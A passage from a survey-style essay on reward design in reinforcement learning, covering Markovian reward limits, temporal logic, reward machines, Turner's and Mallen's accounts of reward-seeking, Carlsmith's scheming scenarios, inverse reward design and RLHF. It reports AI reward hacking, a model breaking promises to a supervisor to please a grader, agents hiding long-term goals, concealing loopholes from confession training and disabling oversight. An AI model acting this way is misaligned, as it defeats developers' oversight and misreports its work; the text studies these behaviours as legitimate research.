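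Pitis also proves that for any fixed γ below 1, there is a reward under which the truly best policy is still the best. However, this reward may rank the other policies in the wrong order, which matters because agents in complicated environments usually don't find the best policy. The formula for the reward also uses the utility of acting optimally from each state, so a designer would need to have solved the problem already.

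### Several objectives, risk, and what might have been

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, also judge a reward by how it ranks all policies, for the same reason. They note that the problem is nearly trivial if a designer only wants one deterministic policy to come out best, because the designer can give a reward of 0 for the action that policy would take and −1 for any other. Alice could do this for the pill robot by rewarding it for giving the pill at breakfast and skipping it at dinner. But she would have to work out the policy herself, and if the patient sleeps through breakfast, the robot would have no incentive to give the pill later.

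By the stricter standard, Skalse and Abate find that Markov rewards fail for most tasks in three families.

The first involves several objectives at once. They prove that one reward can replace several only if the designer wants a fixed weighted sum of them. Suppose a delivery robot serves two villages, and the designer judges it by the average service to the worse-off one. Going north every day gives an average of 10 deliveries to the northern village and 0 to the southern one, going south reverses those numbers, and tossing a coin each morning gives each village 5. The designer prefers the coin, but under any single reward, the coin's expected return is halfway between those of the other two policies, so it can't beat both.

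The second such goal is avoiding risk. Many people would take a guaranteed reward of 5 over a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this with a utility function in which each extra unit adds less than the one before. Skalse and Abate show that a designer can't give the return this shape by choosing different Markov rewards. If γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, their returns differ only by a constant and a change of scale. Whether a gamble is worth taking may also depend on how much the agent has already won, which can't be determined from the current step alone. A suitable reward does exist in some environments, but finding it takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same reward would produce different behaviour elsewhere.

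Skalse and Abate call the third family modal tasks, which concern what an agent *could* do. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start". The agent need never return, so its actions alone don't show whether it has obeyed. In a known environment, the designer can list the states from which the agent can't return and penalise them. No single reward does this in every environment, except where the "could" makes no real difference. I think this is the most worrying gap of the three, since instructions to avoid irreversible side effects tend to take this form.

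Agents can still learn many of these tasks with specialised algorithms. For modal tasks, Skalse and Abate sketch an agent that separately learns how well it could return to the start and uses that estimate in computing its reward, but they do not test it.

### "Always" and "eventually"

If some goals are awkward to express as rewards, a designer could express them in linear temporal logic instead. Engineers developed this logic to check that hardware and software behave correctly, and it has operators for "always", "eventually" and "next". "The pole always stays up" and "the car eventually reaches the goal" can each be written as one short formula. The agent then tries to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula.

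The drawback of writing goals in linear temporal logic (LTL) is that many of them can't be learned with guarantees. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that an algorithm can guarantee it has probably found a nearly optimal policy, after a finite number of interactions with an unknown environment, only for formulas that a fixed number of steps can settle. "The light is on for the next two steps" is such a formula, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the trap" aren't.

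Their example is an environment with two actions, which can be pictured as buttons. Each press of one button has a small probability *p* of sending the agent to the goal, and each press of the other has the same probability of sending it into a trap it can't escape. Otherwise nothing happens. If the agent presses the right button forever, it will reach the goal with probability 1, and if it presses the wrong one forever, it never will. Until something happens, it can only guess which button is which.

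To be right with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least this many tries:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For 90% confidence, that is about 1,600 tries when *p* is one in a thousand and about 1.6 million when *p* is one in a million. The agent doesn't know *p*, so no number of tries is certain to be enough. Yang and colleagues ran several existing algorithms on this problem, and the number of samples the algorithms needed rose steeply as *p* fell, as the theorem predicts.

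Discounting rewards avoids the problem, but only by giving less weight to the distant future. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the right button is worth only about 0.0001 when *p* is one in a million. A wrong guess loses almost no value, so the agent is "nearly optimal" whichever button it chooses. But a designer who wants the agent to reach the goal eventually, however long it takes, would not consider the mistake negligible.

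In practice, designers can work around this limit. They can replace "always" with "for the next 100 steps", or use prior knowledge of the smallest probability in the environment, which rules out arbitrarily rare events. Other methods relax the formula in a way that resembles discounting, or provide the best guarantee available when time runs out. I don't think the theorem is a reason to avoid temporal logic, since a guarantee that covers every possible environment is a demanding requirement.

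### How much memory repairs, and at what price

The natural reply to most of these cases is that the designer left something out of the state, and this reply has a lot of merit. Rewards can express both the pill task and the same-direction task once the state includes a tiny amount of memory, so the difficulty comes from a mismatch between the task and the chosen description of the world. Rewards can also express risk aversion, at least within an episode, if the state includes the total won so far. The reward for a step can then be the change in, say, the square root of that total, which makes a certain 5 worth 2.24 and a 50% chance of 11 worth 1.66.

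Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply. They restrict themselves to Markov rewards partly because these are standard and partly because rewards that depend on whole histories may be very hard to learn from. A reward machine keeps the problem manageable by storing only the parts of the history that matter, but somebody has to know which parts those are.

The designer's main burden is choosing what the agent should remember and detect. For the coffee robot, a person had to decide that having coffee was worth remembering and that breaking a decoration was worth detecting. Toro Icarte and colleagues' method also requires a labelling function, a program that reports when each event has occurred. "The robot is at the coffee machine" is easy to detect on a grid but much harder to detect from a camera. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) assigns probabilities to events and machine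 states instead of treating them as simply true or false.

The agent also needs the memory. If the reward depends on whether the patient has had a pill but the robot has no record of it, the robot still has to guess at dinner whether the patient has had one. A neural network with its own memory might learn to keep this record, but the reward may not help it much. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes tasks where rewards arrive when the memory should change from tasks where they don't. The coffee task is of the second kind because picking up the coffee earns no reward.

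Adding memory also gives the agent more to learn. Each yes-or-no fact it remembers can double the number of states, so ten can multiply it by 1,024. Toro Icarte and colleagues make the learning easier by showing the agent how the reward machine works. After every step, the agent calculates what reward it would have received in each of the machine's states, and learns from all of them. A robot that wanders into the office without coffee can then use what it learned about reaching the office when it has coffee to deliver.

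I think a reward machine counts as long-term structure that people build into the reward by hand, so these cases give some support to the claim about long-term preferences. But the reward machine for the coffee task gives a reward only on delivery. Its designer supplied a memory of the stages but no bonus for completing them. Other machines do reward intermediate stages, such as one in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) that gives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for three errands done in the right order. Those intermediate rewards may speed up learning, but a task can need memory without needing them.

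Some of the gaps remain however much the agent remembers. A complete history of what a robot did doesn't settle whether it could have returned to the start. Nor does memory help with the two villages, because the designer there cares about an average over many possible days, and each history contains only what actually happened. (If the designer wanted both villages served equally *within* each day, a record of the day's deliveries would be enough.)

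Memory also doesn't help a designer who has no ranking to express, a case the completeness axiom rules out. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues ask how anyone would measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale. A person may decline to rank the two without being confused. Abel and colleagues grant that the reward hypothesis has served the field well and say "dogma" is a harsher word than it deserves. They advise checking what a goal loses when someone writes it as a reward, and staying open to constraints, logical formulas and other ways of stating goals.

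## The view that reward shapes an agent's aims without becoming them

In 2022 Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, argued that agents generally don't come to want what their rewards express. In Turner's phrase, "reward is not the optimization target". Reward changes an agent during training, and the trained agent may want something else. On this view, a reward that perfectly describes a thirty-year goal need not produce an agent with that goal, and a reward for something that happens in the next second may produce an agent that plans for decades. If Turner is right, it matters less whether a reward can express a goal.

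### A number that changes weights

Turner starts from the policy-gradient update used in training, in which the reward affects how far and in which direction the weights move. The policy needn't contain any representation of reward, and many agents never receive the reward as an input. The weights remain after training stops and there are no more rewards.

Turner's argument contains three claims:

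1. Reward is not an agent's target *by definition*. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward, but whether a trained policy tries to do that is a question of fact.
2. In realistic settings, a reward function doesn't represent a goal. A goal ranks outcomes, whereas a reward reinforces some computations and weakens others. Reward shaping is the clearest case, since an engineer who rewards a step towards the exit doesn't think the step is good in itself.
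3. Systems trained this way won't primarily pursue the reward signal for its own sake.

Only the third claim is a forecast, and the first two could be true even if it turned out to be false.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising a can, reaching for it and turning towards the bin. Later the robot learns what the button does. A robot that wanted reward would now try to press the button itself. But training has so far strengthened this robot's thoughts about rubbish, and Turner sees no reason for it to start caring about the button. The robot even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to keep pressing it, and less rubbish would reach the bin. Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, added that the robot might still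 seize the button to stop anyone from changing its aims, in which case it would be seeking power rather than reward.

The fact that training selects agents for high reward doesn't by itself show that they will want high reward, although they might. Turner points out that evolution selected animals for spreading their genes, yet few people have that as their aim. Selection also can't separate reward from whatever always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in every training room, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

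Some algorithms have been proven to reach the reward-maximising policy, but Turner points out that the proofs assume the agent explores everything. Under that assumption, if the most rewarding thing in the world were a drug on another continent, the agent would eventually go there and take it. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, and a sensible one can decline to try the drug.

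### Lasting values from brief rewards

Shard theory is Turner and Pope's account of how people come to have values. It defines a value as a "shard", an influence on decisions that past rewards have built up and that particular situations activate. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates this with friendship. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds. The brain then works out which thoughts led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and makes similar thoughts more likely. After many such events, the person generally tends to seek out and look after friends.

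The reward in this story is brief and carries no information about the next decade, yet people keep friends for life and make sacrifices for them. Turner explains this by saying that a planning agent judges possible futures by what it already cares about. Someone who values a friend can foresee that moving abroad would end the friendship, and may stay for that reason, without any reward for staying. People also tend to avoid becoming someone who no longer cares about their friends, so the same foresight protects the value they place on friendship.

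If this is right, long-term preferences don't require long-term structure in the reward. *Scheming AIs* gives a supporting example from evolution, which has been running for only a few billion years and so can't have selected anyone for the effects of their actions in a trillion years. Some people nevertheless try to improve the world on that timescale.

People are good evidence that such preferences can arise, but poor evidence of how easily they do. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning, partly because they define the term differently. The brain's rewards may also be less simple than the smile example suggests, because evolution had a long time to adjust them. And much of what people want comes from their culture. So a designer can't infer that a simple reward will produce lasting values, let alone the intended ones.

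### Agents that plan, and agents that learn to adapt

Turner's essay was mainly about "model-free" methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy without building a model of the world to plan with. Critics object that the most capable agents will plan, and that planners do aim at reward. AlphaZero, the Go program, searches through possible continuations and at each step of the search follows the action

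$$a = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + u(s,a) \,\right]$$

where *Q* is the average predicted result after that move, and *u* is a bonus for moves the search has tried less often. Since the result of the game is the reward, AlphaZero chooses moves by how much reward it predicts.

Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a perfect reward-maximiser, would pursue reward, but doesn't expect the same of search guided by a neural network. The two sides are partly talking about different things. AlphaZero pursues wins, which are what its reward measures. But it searches only over moves on a board, so altering the score is never an option, and we can't tell from its play whether it would prefer a win or a falsified record of one.

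Human planners are a harder case for both sides. Many people say they would refuse to enter a machine that simulated a perfectly pleasant life, which suggests that they care about the world and not only about reward. One critic argues that people pursue reward but do it badly, and that a more rational planner would come closer to maximising it. Turner concedes that some people value reward itself, and that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

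Another objection, which applies even to the simple algorithms Turner had in mind, is that a training rule that only adjusts weights can produce a policy that looks for reward. In a simple example, one lever gives a reward of 1, another gives 0, and the two swap places from time to time. If the left lever gives the reward at first, a network without memory learns to pull it, and after a swap keeps pulling left until further training slowly undoes the habit. If the network instead has a memory and is shown the rewards it has received, the same training rule can teach it to keep track of which lever gives the reward. When the levers swap, it pulls the wrong one perhaps five times and then switches, even if its weights are now frozen.

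This example shows that simple updates can produce a reward-seeker, but not that they usually do, because the network had to see its own rewards and train in a setting where the source of reward kept changing. With the levers, getting the reward is also the whole task, so the example doesn't show whether an agent would choose the reward or the finished task if it could have only one. Turner uses that choice to test whether an agent is a reward optimiser, which would reliably prefer reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward.

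### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

By 2025, language models were often passing coding tests without solving the problem, and many people asked Turner whether this refuted the thesis. Turner replied in December that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. A model may find an unintended way to earn a high score, such as writing the expected answers into its code, or it may pursue the score itself, such as by overwriting the program that computes it. Turner's forecast concerned only the second, and nearly all known cases were examples of the first. When researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step into changing its own reward function, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

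The boundary between the two behaviours can be unclear. One model that had to speed up a function changed the timer to return zero. Whether this was tampering with the reward depends on whether the timer counts as part of the reward function or as an input to it.

A model's written reasoning isn't conclusive evidence of what it wants. Turner lists four possible explanations for a model writing that it should do something to get higher reward. It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating texts about AI. Or it may want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

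Turner did withdraw a 2022 argument that training can't reinforce thoughts about reward because an agent knows nothing about reward early in training. Language models begin reinforcement learning after training on a great deal of text about reward, including stories about AIs that crave it. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than before, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. To disprove this prediction, a model would have to choose reward over the finished task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and also try to influence the reward signal itself without having been instructed or specially trained to do so.

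Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested a weaker kind of reward-seeking. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its work, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure this, they made two copies of a model and trained each to predict a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who value honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

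The models were checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Over the training run, the models also became more likely to side with the grader against users or developers on trivial coding style choices, such as which kind of loop to use.

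This is good evidence that training can make a language model more responsive to what it thinks earns reward, so these models don't fit well with the view that a policy never represents reward. It does not refute Turner's forecast. Before seeing any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as one of the two copies did afterward, so most of the gap came from the other copy, which believed honesty would be rewarded. Neither copy had to tamper with a reward signal. Højmark and colleagues also say that their definition doesn't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval as an end from one that seeks it as a means.

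A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit without considering the grader, and a reward-seeker may behave flawlessly as long as it expects good behaviour to be rewarded.

### Different motives, the same reward

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set out a more general account, which they call the behavioral selection model. It treats an AI's behaviour as the product of "cognitive patterns", meaning computations that influence what the AI does. Some patterns lead to actions that cause training to strengthen those patterns and developers to deploy the resulting AI. The behavioral selection model predicts that these patterns will tend to control the AI's behaviour once deployed.

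Take an agent that learns to write code and receives a reward when the code passes a set of tests. Several motives would lead it to write passing code:

| Motive | Why it leads to passing code | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Passing the tests earns reward | Does what it thinks a grader would reward |
| A far-reaching goal, such as long-term power | A high score helps it reach deployment, where it can do more | Cooperates until it has a chance to act on the goal, perhaps by disabling oversight |
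| A mixture of narrower drives | It has learned to satisfy tests, copy in expected answers and flatter users | Keeps similar habits, which may work badly in unfamiliar settings |

If all three earn the highest possible reward, reward alone can't determine which one arises. An agent that simply wanted to write the code its user asked for could also do well if the tests were accurate.

Which motive an agent ends up with must depend on something else, such as how easily a network can represent each one or which one it happens to learn first. Mallen develops these arguments in *Fitness-Seekers*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A single aim that applies to every task may have an advantage over a mixture of drives, because every task reinforces it. A far-reaching goal is also a single aim, but an agent with one must keep working out that a high score serves it. An agent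 that wants the score directly doesn't need this extra reasoning, which might fade during training because it never improves the score.

Mallen's wider term "fitness-seeker" covers any agent that wants to be selected, or wants something closely tied to selection. One kind wants reward in the current episode. Another wants the return from its current action onwards. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is standard for language models, these two behave identically in training. But the second kind cares only about the action it is taking now, so it might be less able to carry out a long plan against its developers. A third kind wants influence over what the AI does in deployment, and would give up reward to get it. Unlike the first kind, it would refuse a high reward for behaviour that would make its developers discard it.

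The behavioral selection model supports the weaker part of Turner's position, that a reward doesn't determine an agent's aim. It doesn't support the forecast that reward-seeking will be rare, and Mallen considers reward-seeking plausible. The model is better at listing candidate motives than at choosing between them. Mallen has since written that the model leaves out what may be the main cause of AI motives, the AI's own reflection on what it wants.

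### Goals that outlast the episode

Carlsmith calls the far-reaching goal in the table a beyond-episode goal. This kind of goal, like the wish for gold coins over all time, concerns consequences that come too late to affect training. *Scheming AIs* describes two ways such a goal might arise.

An agent might acquire a long-term goal simply because it works well enough in training. Aims don't come with time limits by default. An agent that has five minutes to solve a maths problem may learn to want the problem solved, and that desire could persist after the five minutes are up. An agent may also measure time in steps or words rather than minutes, so that a limit it learned in training doesn't correspond to any fixed period outside it. Reflection could also produce a long-term goal. An agent that starts with a mix of impulses about gold coins might think them over and conclude that it really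 wants as many coins as possible, with no time limit.

On the other hand, training pushes against such a goal when the goal reduces the agent's reward, for example if the agent spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within the next century. Developers can look for these cases by offering the agent fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and training it not to accept. This works best before the agent understands that it is in training. Once it does, it may turn down the offer so that its goal stays hidden and intact.

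In Carlsmith's second scenario, the goal arises *because* it raises the agent's score. An agent that understands its situation might want to satisfy its curiosity during the episode, which distracts it from its task. Extending that curiosity over all time could raise its score. The agent would then have a reason to perform well now, so that it survives training and can explore later.

It is doubtful whether training could find this change. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights, makes many tiny changes and favours those that immediately improve the score. Slightly more patient curiosity may give the agent no reason to behave differently. Carlsmith compares this to trying to make someone who mainly wants to spend time with their family devoted to the far future by slightly adjusting their synapses. But he doesn't rule it out, since people have had similar doubts about whether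 eyes could evolve. In 2023 Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that a somewhat better-than-human AI would perform well in training partly to gain power later. This estimate assumed that the AI pursued goals coherently, understood its situation and was trained by standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks.

Developers could also deliberately give an agent long-term goals without waiting for long-term results. For example, a company could reward an agent immediately for decisions that experts expect to raise profits over several years. If the experts judge well enough, the agent's best way to earn the reward may be to aim at long-term profit.

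An agent that wants reward itself might likewise care about it only in the current episode, or in later ones too. A 2026 analysis that Mallen contributed to gives reasons to expect either. Texts about AI usually refer to all copies of a model by one name, so a model may begin reinforcement learning with a broad idea of "itself" and count other copies' rewards as its own. Training that connects episodes would work against this. Some developers train a model to confess, in a separate episode, to any cheating in an earlier one. A model that cared about future rewards might keep quiet so that nobody fixed the loophole, and it would lose reward for the poor confession. It might then stop caring about later episodes, or learn to confess while still caring about them.

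For reward-seekers in the near future, the analysis tentatively gives a 55% chance that they care only about the current episode, a 25% chance that they care about later episodes and protect that aim from training, and a 20% chance that they care about later episodes but don't protect that aim. These figures are informed guesses.

An agent that leaves training with short-term aims may not keep them. Redwood Research argues that an aim such as "maximise current reward" gives an agent little reason to preserve that aim. If the agent also has a weak long-term goal, that goal may gradually take over as the agent reflects. The agent could then have a long-term preference that nobody wrote into the reward and that the designer had little influence over.

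### Byrnes and the design of reward functions

Turner concludes that researchers should stop looking for rewards that would be safe to maximise and ask instead how training builds good motives. Steven Byrnes agrees that rewards and motives are different, but he wants much more research on reward functions because they are a tiny part of an agent's code with an enormous effect on what it does. For example, if an engineer reversed the sign of AlphaZero's reward, the same program would learn to lose with superhuman skill.

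Byrnes expects future agents to make plans and judge them by learned estimates of value. Training pulls these estimates towards the real reward, but the two can differ in new situations, and the agent acts on the estimates. For example, some people refuse to try an addictive drug because they judge taking it to be a bad plan, even though their brains would register the drug as rewarding. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, and so in effect edit their own reward function to match their judgement. People may admire that choice, but a programmer would worry about an agent that edited its own reward function. The reward corrects a bad estimate only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself onto the internet.

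Training can therefore go too far or stop too soon. If the agent's motives fit the reward too closely, the agent will exploit every mistake in the reward. If training stops early, the motives depend on what the agent happened to experience, and it is hard to predict how they will extend to new situations. Byrnes has no general solution to this.

In practice, a penalty for lying applies only when the agent is caught. Byrnes calls rewards "behaviorist" if they depend on an agent's outward behaviour and its effects, and argues that they will teach a capable agent to misbehave in secret. Human social instincts seem to work differently. Most people would not harm a friend even if nobody could find out, and the thought of a distant friend's suffering is itself unpleasant.

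Byrnes hypothesizes that the brain has inborn detectors for faces, voices and human touch, which train another circuit to recognise other people. That circuit also responds to thoughts about people, and its responses produce real rewards and penalties. When no one is present, the circuit stays active but stops learning. If it kept learning, a person would find that ignoring an absent friend has no immediate consequences and would gradually stop caring. A related drive rewards people for imagining that others approve of them, which may help explain why they follow rules when alone.

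A reward of this kind can support long-term preferences in a way that a reward for outward results can't. Someone who believes a decision will hurt their grandchildren in forty years feels bad about it now, so the penalty doesn't have to wait for the event. This gives qualified support to the claim that long-term preferences need structure in the reward. Here, the structure determines what the reward can respond to and doesn't include rewards for the intermediate stages of a task. Shard theory attributes less to such inborn machinery and more to ordinary learning from simple rewards, and brain experiments have not yet shown which account is correct.

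Byrnes also distinguishes designing a reward from describing the motives an agent should have. "Care about people" is a description in words, whereas a reward function has to be code that runs. If engineers could write the desired motive perfectly as code, they could build it into the planner and do without the reward. To copy the human arrangement, they would need a way to tell from a network's activity when it is thinking about a person, even though the network developed its own concepts. Byrnes regards the account of the brain as a sketch that needs much more experimental data.

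## The view that a written reward is only evidence of what people want

Byrnes argues that nobody can write down a reward that would make a capable agent care about people. One response is to treat the written reward as evidence of the designer's objective rather than as final. On this view, designers can't foresee every situation an agent will meet, so the agent should stay uncertain about the objective in situations they didn't anticipate. This matters more for longer tasks, because a designer may be able to test most of what could happen in ten minutes but not in ten years.

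The same gap appears when people use trained AI agents. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a user's prompt as a lossy version of what the user has in mind, because it leaves out constraints the user took for granted and options they had already rejected. An agent can follow the prompt exactly and still do something the user didn't want.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this view into an algorithm. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where it can. She tests her reward on maps of dirt and grass, and it works. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never thought about, and if it takes her reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

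Inverse reward design instead treats the reward Alice wrote for the training environment as evidence of what she wants. It assumes that the more a reward led to behaviour she really wanted *in that environment*, the more likely she was to write it. The robot uses this assumption to infer from the reward which objectives she might have had.

The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let *w̃* be the weights Alice wrote and *w* a candidate for the weights she really meant. The probability of the candidate is

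$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

φ̃ is the average amount of each feature that a robot following Alice's reward encounters in training, so *w*<sup>⊤</sup>φ̃ is how highly the candidate scores that behaviour. The number β sets how skilled the robot assumes Alice is, and *P*(*w*) is the candidate's prior probability. The term *Z̃*(*w*) sums the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written, so that a candidate doesn't become more probable just by scoring all behaviour highly.

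The training maps contain no lava, so the lava feature in φ̃ would be zero whatever reward Alice wrote. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the numerator and the denominator, which means her reward provides no evidence about lava, although it is good evidence about grass.

Suppose the target is worth 20 and each step on dirt costs 1. The direct route crosses four cells of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses eight cells of dirt. The robot considers three equally likely values for a lava cell:

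| Value of a lava cell | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 16 | 12 |
| +10 | 26 | 12 |
| Average | 16 | 12 |
| Worst case | 6 | 12 |

A robot that maximises its average reward across the candidate reward functions still drives through the lava. Averaging gives the same plan as using the candidates' mean as the reward, so the robot's uncertainty has no effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, which here is the detour.

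Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because it compares candidate rewards that have no common zero. If the designer arbitrarily assigns zero to one option under every candidate, the robot will pick that option unless another is better under all of them. The best-performing choice assigned zero reward to the average features of the training environment. When unsure, the robot then tends to act much as it did in training.

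### Testing it on lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often a robot's route touched lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In the simpler tests, the robot had a detector for each kind of terrain, including lava. Robots using inverse reward design avoided the lava reliably, while robots that took the reward literally often didn't.

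One of these tests modelled reward hacking. Two sensors agreed about every cell in training, but in the test, one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The written reward relied on one sensor, although a reward based on the other would have worked equally well in training. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector. It received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fitted a reward function to 1,000 examples of those three terrains. Inverse reward design still steered the robot away from lava, because reward functions that penalised lava's unusual numbers were as plausible as the one the designer wrote. Every method did much worse when a classifier first labelled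 each cell as dirt, grass or target. With many lava cells on a map, the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one as a target.

These are small grid worlds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. This is probably the method's most serious weakness for long-term goals. Almost any plan that runs for years leads to situations the designer never tested, so an agent that assumes the worst in every unfamiliar situation may do very little.

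### Getting more evidence from the designer

More evidence would let an agent be less cautious. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each training environment. The algorithm treats each reward as a separate piece of evidence about what the person wants and multiplies the probabilities together. Users designed rewards for a grid world and for a robot arm working near a person and fragile objects. They took 51.4% less time on average than when they wrote one reward for all the environments. In new environments, the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour was also 69.8% smaller.

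The method helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. In the grid study, though, the experimenters showed the 30 participants the correct behaviour and asked for a reward that would produce it. That tests whether people can express a goal they already know, but people don't know many of their long-term goals so precisely.

An agent can also ask questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who tunes a flight-booking agent until it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the agent never wrongly picked one during her tests, so her final reward is no evidence of how much she dislikes them. The agent asks her to choose between two rewards, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but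 choosing the second shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

In simulations, asking questions that offered a few options worked better than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. But Mindermann and colleagues note that the agent can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. Alice could answer many questions about dirt and grass without revealing anything about lava. Either someone has to anticipate lava, or the agent has to ask about it when it encounters it.

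### Replacing the written reward

Other methods don't use a written reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers one from a person's behaviour, although many rewards can explain the same behaviour and the inferred one may fail in a new setting. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two further problems. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning shouldn't learn to want coffee for itself. And a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible isn't giving the robot a good lesson in how to make it.

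"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a game with two players, a human and a robot, who both receive the human's reward. Only the human knows the numbers that define it. The robot therefore benefits from learning what the human wants, and the human benefits from teaching the robot.

In one version, the human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the human and a staple 0.49. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that expects the human to act this way, and considers all preferences equally likely beforehand, would infer a clear liking for paperclips and make 90 of them, for a total value of 46.9. If the human instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 to signal that she is nearly indifferent. A robot that understands the signal then makes 50 of each, and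 the total value is 51.

Such games are hard to solve. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier work had about ten or fewer possible values for the hidden reward, whereas its Minecraft-like building environment has about 10<sup>400</sup>. For a repeated version of the game, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that achieve at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of the best possible result in the long run, and proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) finds exact solutions for long tasks, but only where the robot can resolve its uncertainty about the human in a single step, which is unlikely to be possible for a person's wishes for the next decade.

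Learning from comparisons is far more common. People see two pieces of behaviour, such as two answers from a language model, and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each piece a score that predicts their choices:

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B, people pick A about 73% of the time. If it scores 3 points higher, they pick it about 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to earn high scores. The method works because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

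*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes learning from human preferences as one stage in training current language models. This stage mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to define, while a separate stage rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Developers also replace some human judgements with judgements from AI systems, and the mix used in the latest models isn't public. In conversations with several turns, people normally compare only the final replies.

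### Judging a long task from a short clip

Few people could watch two ten-year histories and choose between them, so people judge short pieces. The agent then has to work out what those judgements imply about the rest.

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) trained agents to follow spoken-style requests in a simulated playhouse, such as putting a tissue roll on the bathtub. Raters watched recordings of five-minute sessions and marked each moment when the agent made progress or went backwards. They made about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 sessions. The team trained a reward model on these marks, then used it to train the agent while also training the agent to imitate people. In live tests with people, the agent succeeded 89% of the time, or 93% of the human rate.

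Agents trained on hand-written rewards for six set tasks did well on those tasks but poorly on people's own requests. This is good evidence that learned rewards can capture what programmers fail to write down, at least over five minutes.

The reward at each step was the change in the model's estimate *U* of how well the session was going:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

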